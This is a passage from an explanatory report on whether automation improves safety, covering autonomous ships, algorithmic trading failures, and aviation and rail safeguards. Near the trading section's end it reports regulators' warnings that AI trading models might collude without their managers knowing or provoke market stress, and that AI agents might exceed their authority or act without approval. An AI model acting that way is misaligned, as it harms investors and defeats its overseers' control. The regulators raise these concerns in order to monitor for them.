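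Aalberg had not expected so many officers to worry about their own skills. One wrote that crews were becoming lazy "because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983, and these officers say they can see it happening.

The survey measures what officers believe, not how often automated ships have accidents. Like the pilots' unions, the officers have jobs at stake. Their answers are most useful as a list of hazards to test. An engineer can cut the power to an autonomous ship and see what it does, or check how its software chooses a route in high waves, without deciding whether the officers were biased.

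The buyers of automated ships have interests too. Aalberg thinks parts of the industry are pushing hard for technology to solve everything, and mentions the ferries due on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing from autumn 2026. Norway's public roads administration required these to run with minimal human intervention. A requirement like this sets how much people should do before anyone knows which division of work between people and machines is safest. A buyer interested only in safety could instead specify how reliably the ferry must avoid collisions, cope with breakdowns and evacuate passengers, and let the operator show how many people that takes.

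### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first international code for these ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code covers cargo ships on which software or remote operators perform functions that an onboard crew otherwise would, even if some people remain aboard. It is voluntary and supplements the existing safety conventions.

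Under the code, the company that wants approval applies to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The company first describes what the ship will do, where and in what conditions it will sail, and which tasks people will do and which software will do. The flag state reviews the preliminary design. The company then tests the systems, in simulation and at sea, before the flag state decides on final approval. A provisional certificate can let the ship operate during the tests, within an area and period that the flag state sets. If the company later changes how the ship operates, it must redo the affected part of the risk assessment. One example in the code is adding a second ship to a control centre whose operators had approval for one.

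The risk assessment has to cover equipment failures, software faults, cyberattacks and events that disable several systems at once. It must also include a plan for when the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits. The ship should then enter a "fallback state", chosen in advance to avoid harm until normal operation resumes. Finding a safe fallback is harder for a ship than for a car, which can often pull over. A ship that stops its engine in a narrow channel drifts, so the right fallback depends on where the ship is, and the code allows for several.

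A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but if anyone is aboard, the master should be aboard too. Command can pass between masters during a voyage, as long as only one holds it at any moment and each has time to understand the situation before taking over. Under the code, operators should also always be able and prepared to take over from the software, though airlines have found it hard to keep people prepared.

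The required level of safety is that "expected of a conventional ship", which is a form of equivalent safety. This standard is hard to apply because the chapters on approval and risk assessment set no maximum accident rate and do not say which conventional ship to compare with. A new vessel with a rested crew is much safer than an old one with a tired crew. The company and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship, so two countries could reasonably reach different answers about the same design.

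A careful assessor can list the ways steering might fail and check that the ship has a response to each, but cannot look up how often officers now deal with such failures, or with problems nobody thought to list.

IMO intends to learn more before it makes the code compulsory. In May, its committee agreed to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies will report how the code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise the phase and left that to the committee's next meeting. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates of that meeting as 14 to 18 December 2026, so the phase still had no framework in early December.

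IMO currently plans to adopt a compulsory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. Some members said the quality of the rules mattered more than the 2030 date. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous ships, asked for strict deadlines and for the phase to identify barriers to adopting the technology.

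The December agenda includes a standard form for reports and a database to hold them. The form could have companies record every time a person overrode the system, why, and how much time was left, along with the hours each ship had sailed. The code already calls for ships to log enough data to reconstruct what the software and the operators did. Comparable reports from conventional ships would be harder to get, since officers who fix a problem rarely write it down, but a sample of ships could start recording them now. If the form covers only accidents, a handful of ships will produce very few reports, and governments could know little more about the safety of crewless ships in 2030 than they do today.

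## Why did trading move from people to algorithms, and what followed?

Trading is a useful comparison for safety-critical roles, although a mispriced share does not kill anyone, as a pilot's error can. Trading firms removed people from most transactions, and a faulty program can do great damage before anyone can stop it. Some of the losses fall on outsiders who had no say in how the firm designed or tested the program.

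### What traders on the floor did

An investor who wants to sell a share rarely arrives at the same moment as one who wants to buy it, so a market maker buys from the first and sells to the second a little later. He quotes a price at which he will buy and a slightly higher one at which he will sell. The difference, called the spread, pays for his work and covers his losses when prices move against him. On the New York Stock Exchange, a "specialist" did this for each stock and had a duty to keep trading orderly.

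Large orders needed a broker as well. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2007) gives the example of a pension fund that wants to buy 30,000 shares of IBM. A floor broker would stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time during the day to avoid driving up the price. A program can also split up an order, and as trading became electronic, it could do so more cheaply than a broker. Algorithms' share of US trading volume rose from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to about a third in 2007.

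Human traders were not a dependable safeguard. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. Automated selling programs added to the fall, but some dealers who were supposed to be there to buy also stopped answering their phones.

### How new rules helped the machines

An electronic order book lists the offers to buy and sell that traders have left with an exchange. A computer matches each new order with the best-priced offer on the other side and, if several have the same price, takes the oldest. A market maker who trades this way does not need to be on a trading floor.

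US regulators encouraged the change, partly in response to a measured problem. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and from 1997 it made dealers display customers' orders that offered better prices. This helped electronic networks compete with the dealers. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from fractions of a dollar to cents, which allowed much narrower spreads. A rule adopted in 2005 protected the best quotes on each exchange only if a computer could accept them immediately, so traders could bypass an exchange that relied on people to respond.

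Investors had a demonstrated need for cheaper trading, but nobody had shown that human traders were causing dangerous failures that machines would prevent. On safety grounds, then, the move to algorithms was technology push.

### The speed race

Once some firms had automated, their rivals had little choice but to follow. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the same index are now worth more, so any market maker who has not yet raised his quotes for them is selling too cheaply. Traders who see the jump race to buy from him before he updates his quotes, a practice known as latency arbitrage. A market maker who updates quotes by hand will lose this race.

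Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the design of exchanges. An exchange's computer handles orders one at a time, earliest first, however small the gap between them. If six equally fast firms react to the same news, and one has an outdated quote to cancel while the other five want to trade against it, the quote's owner will be too late five times in six. That firm has to charge investors a wider spread to cover the losses. Any of the six can improve its odds by becoming faster, but once the others catch up, the odds return to what they were and all six have paid for the equipment.

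The equipment can be very expensive. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites a privately built $300 million cable between Chicago and the New York area that cut the round trip by about 3 milliseconds. Budish and colleagues examined one common trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed, so firms were using more expensive equipment to compete for the same gains.

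Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second or so and treat all orders arriving between auctions as simultaneous. A market maker's computer would nearly always have time to cancel an outdated quote. If it didn't, the firms trying to trade against it would have to compete on price, and being a microsecond faster would gain them almost nothing.

The race's cost to investors was hard to measure because ordinary market data omit the orders that arrive too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records for nine weeks in 2015, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and in about 4 per cent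 of races the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these stocks, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all the trading outside races, the cost came to 0.53 basis points, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade, which few investors would notice. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent, and that the sums at stake in the world's stock markets were around $5 billion a year. They measured the London races directly but extrapolated the worldwide figure from that one exchange.

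The race for speed also discouraged safety checks, because checks take time. Before 2011, some US brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's own controls. This appealed to clients who competed on speed, but it left the broker responsible for orders it had never examined.

### What investors gained

Trading became cheaper as algorithms spread, but so much else changed at the same time that the trend alone does not show why. To separate the effect of algorithms from other causes, Hendershott and colleagues studied the introduction of a new quoting system at the New York Stock Exchange. Until early 2003, specialists there published the best available quotes by hand. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Fresh quotes are especially useful to algorithms. Because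 the exchange switched its stocks over in stages, the researchers could compare stocks that had the new system with stocks that did not yet have it.

"Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?" estimates algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to the value traded, because its data did not show which orders came from computers. For the largest stocks, there was one message for every $7,000 of trading in 2001 and one for every $1,100 by the end of 2005. The New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic quotes in 2003 increased message traffic, and spreads on large stocks narrowed. Traders posting quotes in those stocks also lost less to better-informed or faster rivals, which fits the idea that algorithms were keeping their quotes up to date. The study found no significant effect for smaller stocks, although the test was weaker there.

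This is good evidence that algorithms lowered the cost of trading large stocks. The estimated effect of algorithms also includes any benefit that human traders got from fresher quotes, but that benefit was probably small. Investors did not receive all of the gain, since the firms that supplied quotes earned more per trade after the switch. Hendershott and colleagues suspected that firms with good algorithms faced little competition at first because rivals needed time to build their own.

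The savings were modest on each share but add up across billions of shares. Over the whole period, a buyer of a large stock paid on average 1.68 cents above the midpoint between the two quoted prices, on a share worth about $46. Aquilina and colleagues, who are critical of the speed race, agree that electronic trading has clearly reduced costs overall, though they add that most of the fall seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over millionths of a second. Average spreads describe ordinary trading, so a market where they are low can still fail badly on a single day.

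### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Investors were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take.

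A rule that bases sales on trading volume fails when the buyers are only passing contracts to each other. The rule looks cautious because high volume normally means that many people want to trade. If 100 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9 in the next. If the buyers then resell to other traders and volume doubles, the program sells 18, although no additional investor wants to own any. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds at the worst point, while adding only about 200 to what they held.

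By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause gave other traders' programs time to send new offers, though it was too short for any person to assess the situation.

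In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade to identify who was on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and by whether the accounts built up large positions. Sixteen accounts, which they called High Frequency Traders, made about 34 per cent of the volume in the three days before the crash. These accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers together never held more than about 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000.

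During the crash, the high-frequency accounts traded as they did on ordinary days, when they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell. They first bought from the fund and others, then sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause, as prices fell further. Unlike the old specialists, they had no duty to keep buying, because the E-mini market imposed none on anyone. The results from Kirilenko and colleagues therefore give little support to the idea that high-frequency firms started the crash, but they do show that these firms' capacity was small compared with their share of trading.

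The fund's part is also disputed. Another study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite found that half of the fund's orders set a price limit, so the program was less indiscriminate than it sounds. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, pleaded guilty to US charges over large orders he had placed in the same market, including on that day, without intending them to be filled. Researchers disagree about how much those orders contributed.

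While the E-mini recovered, some individual shares kept falling. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if a price drops to a set level, and there were now hardly any buyers for their shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but FOW reported that many others at badly depressed prices stood, so an investor whose shares had sold for half their value had no remedy.

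The New York Stock Exchange had kept a human safeguard for such moments. When a share's price moved sharply, the exchange slowed trading in it so that people on the floor could find buyers. It did so for many shares that afternoon, but orders could go to other exchanges, where trading continued at full speed.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its computers traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure to a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

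The function, called Power Peg, was part of the system that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped it once a customer had received all the shares ordered. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code to them. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

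From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, incoming orders switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

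Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the open, but the screen they were watching did not display the firm's limits, could not block orders, and fell behind when volume was high. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that would enforce it. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

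Knight's staff were trying to work out what the system had been doing while it lost about $10 million a minute, which was the position Bainbridge had warned about. Disconnecting the system would have been safer than repairing it, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

Knight took most of the loss. Still, in 37 stocks its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Some investors who traded in those minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks. Within days Knight needed outside investors to rescue it, and it merged with a rival the following year.

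### Limits, pauses and kill switches

When Knight failed, existing rules already covered much of what went wrong. The SEC had proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the May 2010 crash, and adopted it that November. The rule requires brokers to block orders that are clearly erroneous, duplicate others or would take the firm past a set financial limit. Most of it had applied since July 2011. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC told Congress it was working with the exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks, and the first began in June 2010.

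| Control | What it does | US position when Knight failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block a firm's orders before they reach the market | Required |
| Single-stock pauses | Stop trading in a share after a sharp move | In force, but not in the first 15 minutes of the day |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Stop all share trading after a very large fall | In force since 1988 |
| Kill switch | Cuts off all of one firm's orders | No specific requirement |
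| Software testing | Finds faults before new code goes live | Covered only by a general duty to control risk |

Trading pauses could not have prevented most of Knight's loss, because large price moves trigger them, and many of the 154 stocks never moved far enough. A limit on Knight's own orders could have stopped the loss early. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the event. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

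Regulators and exchanges then added more controls. In 2013 US exchanges began replacing the single-stock pauses with price bands, which reject trades too far from the recent average price. Exchanges also began offering kill switches. In 2014 the SEC required testing at exchanges and other central systems, but not at most brokers. The European Union went further in 2018 and required firms that use trading algorithms to test them and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

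The controls have had problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, turbulent morning trading triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in US shares and funds, and traders could not easily value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading. Controls can also stop only part of a mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's pre-trade limits blocked part of the order and prevented a far larger loss, but warnings again had no effect, as the trader dismissed a long list of them without having to read it. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

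### Who assessed the risk

Trading firms could calculate what an algorithm would earn, and could usually start using it without the kind of approval an aircraft needs. They also assessed their own safeguards. Knight's compliance department did this before the market access rule took effect, mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

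Even a thorough review would have covered only one firm, but much of the danger in the 2010 crash came from how different firms' programs reacted to each other. None of those firms had much reason to study these reactions or enough data to do so. Regulators had the data but used it to reconstruct the crash afterwards. Public bodies assessed much of the risk after outsiders had lost money, even though private firms had assessed the gains in advance.

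Firms still do most of the checking. In August 2025 a review of controls at algorithmic trading firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found improvements since its previous review in 2018, but also gaps in testing and in some compliance teams' technical knowledge. A compliance officer who does not understand the software can confirm that a control exists, as Knight's did, but not judge whether it is enough.

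Newer AI systems make that judgement harder, because their developers do not write out the trading rules the systems follow. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models might all sell at once. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might collude with other models without its managers knowing. The committee presented these as possibilities to monitor and reported no such crash. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms said only about 2 per cent of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions.

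FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, added AI agents to its 2026 oversight report. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user intended, or pursue a badly chosen goal at investors' expense. It also found that brokers were using generative AI mainly to summarise and extract information. Pre-trade limits can block an agent's oversized order whatever the reason for it, but they are much less useful when many agents sell at the same time and each stays within its own limit.

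## When has automation answered a measured safety need?

Airlines, shipowners and trading firms mostly started from what a machine could do or save. In three other cases, people had first counted the deaths from crews flying airliners into hillsides, aircraft colliding in the air, and trains running past stop signals. Regulators or legislators then required a device to prevent each kind of accident. These well-known cases were chosen for contrast, not at random. A device that was introduced to meet a measured need but failed would be harder to find, so these cases can't show that automation bought for safety usually works.

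### Ground-proximity warning

In the late 1960s, hundreds of people died in accidents in which a qualified crew flew a working airliner into the ground without realising it was there. A study described in Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* concluded that a warning of approaching terrain could have prevented most of these accidents. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* puts the earlier rate at about 3.5 fatal accidents a year among large passenger aircraft.

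On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach without giving a minimum altitude, and the captain chose 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. He noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that area, but decided the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. It had a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, and a warning horn. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the horn first sounded seconds before impact, too late to help.

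The ground-proximity warning system (GPWS) also uses a radio altimeter, but it calculates how fast the ground is approaching. If that rate is too high, a recorded voice tells the crew to pull up. Some airlines were already installing it voluntarily, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. After the crash, the FAA ordered all US airlines to fit it by December 1975, without waiting for the NTSB's report. The earlier study had given good reason to think a warning would help, but it had not shown how reliably crews would obey one.

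The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 727-231*, credits GPWS and its successor with helping to cut the rate of these crashes from one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. Other changes contributed. After TWA 514, the FAA made controllers include altitude restrictions in approach clearances and gave them an automatic alert for aircraft at the wrong altitude, and approach charts became clearer.

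Early versions of GPWS gave many false alarms, so crews learned to doubt its warnings. Even a correct warning did not always prevent a crash. In 1978 a National Airlines 727 was approaching Pensacola, Florida, in fog when its GPWS sounded. The captain slowed the descent, and the flight engineer switched off the warning. The captain took the silence to mean he had fixed the problem, and the aircraft came down in the bay, where three passengers drowned.

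The original system also sensed only the ground directly below the aircraft, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside. In 1995 a Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight computer. An enhanced version, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the world's terrain and can warn much earlier. Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance Technology* (2006) argues that the enhanced version would have saved lives at Cali.

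TWA 514 also exposed a problem that no cockpit device could solve. In October 1974 another airline's crew had made the same early descent towards Dulles, landed safely and reported it to their employer. The airline warned its own pilots and contacted the Dulles tower, but the NTSB found that the FAA had no formal system for collecting such reports. In 1975 the FAA set up what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Task Force on flight engineers later consulted.

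### Collision avoidance

American engineers had worked on collision avoidance since 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and 128 people died. In 1978 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego, killing 144. On 31 August 1986, an Aeroméxico DC-9 approaching Los Angeles hit a small Piper over the suburb of Cerritos, and 82 people died, 15 of them on the ground. The Piper had entered restricted airspace without clearance, and the controller had not noticed it.

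The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each one will come close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

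The FAA had chosen the TCAS design in 1981, and airlines had tried prototypes on scheduled flights. In December 1987 Congress required it on airliners with more than 30 seats. The Cerritos collision only partly supported the case for TCAS. Because the Piper's transponder did not report its altitude, TCAS could have alerted the DC-9's crew to the Piper but could not have told them whether to climb or descend. The FAA addressed this problem separately by requiring altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports.

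Mid-air collisions are so rare that comparing their numbers before and after TCAS was introduced reveals little about its effect. The European air traffic agency Eurocontrol has estimated that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about fivefold, but the estimate comes from simulated encounters and depends on how often pilots are assumed to follow its instructions. TCAS also gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground. The airliner that collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 was too low to receive one.

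The worst new problem appeared on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
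|---:|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend; TCAS tells them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to Zurich |
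| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board.

The BFU blamed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it rather than TCAS. It also found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that the Swiss company had tolerated for years.

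TCAS and controllers had conflicted before. Albright (2012) explains in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules already directed pilots to follow TCAS, but the international rules did not specify which instruction took priority. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a controller contradicted TCAS. The international rules gave TCAS priority only in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

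### Automatic train protection

In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB soon asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, to study automatic train control. *Trains* reported that over the next five decades the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that it said such a system could have prevented, and that these accidents killed 305 people. In September 2008 a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. The NTSB concluded that sending text messages had distracted the commuter train's driver, according to a text reproduced by Metroforensics (2018).

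Congress responded within weeks by requiring positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous gases. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes equipment that continuously calculates a train's stopping distance from its speed, its weight and the slope of the track. If the train is about to pass a stop signal or exceed a speed limit, PTC warns the driver, then applies the brakes. The driver can't release them until the train has stopped. PTC doesn't replace signals, dispatchers or drivers.

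The accident record before the law showed a real hazard and a remedy that could reduce it, but not whether the remedy was worth its price. The economist Jerry Ellig found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the congressional hearings and committee reports. The FRA made its own estimate of costs and benefits a year after the law passed, in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Roskind, 2009). It gave later costs and benefits less weight by discounting them at two standard rates.

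| FRA estimate over 20 years | Discounted at 3% a year | Discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected cost | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Cost on the most favourable assumptions | $9.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Safety benefit | $0.67 billion | $0.44 billion |
| Expected cost per dollar of safety benefit | about $20 | about $22 |

The FRA acknowledged that "the costs would far exceed the benefits", but the law required it to proceed. Even if it had doubled the value it placed on every death, injury and wrecked train, the costs would still have been about ten times the benefits. Roskind thought that fuel savings and better use of the track might eventually close the gap, but nobody had yet demonstrated the necessary technology.

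The NTSB's count averages about six deaths a year, while collisions at level crossings kill more than 200 people a year in the United States. Billions spent on crossings might have saved more lives, though Congress was not choosing between the two. Supporters of PTC reasonably argued that a collision that released poisonous gas in a city could kill far more people than past accidents suggest, so an estimate based on those accidents may understate the risk. PTC still met a demonstrated need in the narrow sense that it was built to reduce a measured harm, but that does not settle whether it was worth its cost.

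The railways finished the work at the end of 2020, after spending roughly $15 billion over 12 years, according to Fortune (2023). The FRA had expected everything except maintenance to cost about $4.8 billion. Even allowing for inflation and discounting, the railways probably spent more than twice that.

The benefit is harder to measure. Main-line collisions fell by 91 per cent between 1975 and 2018, before PTC was fully in place, according to Trains. The railways' trade association, the AAR, reported in *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025* that incidents linked to human factors fell by 19.7 per cent that year. But PTC had been running on all the required lines for four years by then, so a one-year fall is weak evidence of its effect.

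Better evidence could come from the railways' reports. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) requires them to count the times PTC intervened and probably prevented an accident. The count will include some cases in which the driver would have braked in time anyway, but it at least records avoided accidents as well as crashes. Nobody keeps an equivalent count for pilots or ships' officers.

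PTC has also caused delays, because a train generally may not leave if the system fails to start. This happened to about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). The agency proposed letting railways keep running trains at reduced speed for 24 hours when a fault affects many trains at once. Unions worried that this would slow repairs.

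PTC cannot prevent some collisions. In March 2024, a freight train near Easton, Pennsylvania, entered a stretch of track where another train was standing. Its driver had permission to proceed at "restricted speed", which means no faster than 20 mph and slowly enough to stop within half the distance he could see. He was going 13 mph on a curve with a poor view, and hit the standing train. A third train then ran into the wreckage. PTC can enforce the 20 mph limit, but the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Multitrain Collision and Derailment* (2025) explains that it lacks the train location information needed to prevent this kind of collision.

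### What happens when a safeguard fails

All three devices leave the pilot or driver in place. If GPWS fails, the crew still have their altimeters and charts, and if PTC fails, the driver still has the signals. Risk should therefore return to roughly its earlier level when one of these devices fails, whereas the failure of a machine that has replaced the person can leave nothing in control.

Suppose a crew alone mishandles 10 in every 1,000 dangerous situations, a crew with a safeguard mishandles 1, and the safeguard is unavailable 1 per cent of the time.

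0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

Now suppose a machine replaces the crew. It also mishandles only 1 situation in 1,000 while it works and is out of action 1 per cent of the time, but nobody is there to take over.

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99

The replacement does slightly worse overall than the original crew, even though it is ten times better when it works. A backup machine would improve the result, but someone has to build it and show that it works. If the automation assists the crew instead of replacing them, the crew can serve as the backup.

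A collision at St. Paul, Minnesota, in August 2021 is close to a real example of the first arrangement. PTC had failed on a Canadian Pacific freight train that morning, and the railway let the train continue. The law then allowed this if the railway was operating at least as safely as it had just before PTC. The driver misjudged his air brakes on a downhill stretch, passed a red signal at about 19 mph and hit a standing train. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Canadian Pacific Railway Raking Collision and Impact with Standing Train* (2022) attributed the accident to his handling of the brakes. The risk before PTC included accidents like this one, and the rules on running without PTC have been stricter since 2023.

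The Überlingen collision does not fit the pattern. TCAS was working in both aircraft, and the Boeing left 36,000 feet only because its crew obeyed it. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS and the Tupolev had descended as it did, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet above it. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, as the investigators concluded in a passage that MiGFlug quotes. Either the controller or TCAS could have separated the aircraft, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which brought them to the same height. In this encounter, adding TCAS while leaving the people in place was worse than not having TCAS.

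So the claim holds best when a device stops working and its users know it has stopped. That condition was not met at Pensacola, where the captain misread the device's silence. A device that gives orders can contradict a person, and one that moves the controls can do harm directly, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. PTC can also overrule the driver, but it does so by stopping the train, which is usually safe and which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

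The people also have to remain as capable as they were before. According to the FAA, pilots testified at the hearing on TWA 514 that they had grown so used to controllers' guidance that they might not know exactly where they were in relation to high ground. They had come to rely on other people, but Bainbridge warned that a dependable machine can have the same effect.

A safeguard's success can also be used to argue for removing a crew member. American railways have cited PTC in arguing that freight trains need only one person in the cab, though in 2024 the FRA adopted a rule that generally requires two. PTC's record on freight trains comes mostly from crews of two, so it is weak evidence of how a lone driver would cope, especially when PTC is down. A second crew member doesn't always prevent errors either, since the train at St. Paul passed the signal with two people in the cab.

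## How much evidence shows that a machine is as safe as a person?

Suppose a railway runs half its freight trains with one person in the cab and half with two. After a year, the one-person trains have had two accidents and the two-person trains one. The difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone could easily produce it. But these figures don't show that the trains are equally safe. A standard calculation puts the accident rate of the one-person trains somewhere between a tenth of the two-person rate and more than a hundred times it.

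A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. If the interval for the ratio of two accident rates includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the two arrangements are about equally safe, which depends on how far the interval extends above 1. A small trial nearly always gives a wide interval, so an employer who needs only a finding of "no significant difference" has a reason to collect little data.

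### The 1981 crew data, reconstructed

The Task Force on flight engineers found no significant difference in crew-related accidents between two- and three-person crews, and concluded that the accident data did not demonstrate a safety advantage for either. McLucas and colleagues published accident rates for each crew size, but calculating an interval also requires the number of accidents for each. If two-person crews made D2 million departures and three-person crews made D3 million, multiplying the rates by the departures must give totals of 74 crew-related accidents and 230 accidents of all kinds. Solving these two equations gives D2 and D3, and therefore the number of accidents for each crew size.

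1.46 × D2 + 1.73 × D3 = 74

2.86 × D2 + 6.28 × D3 = 230

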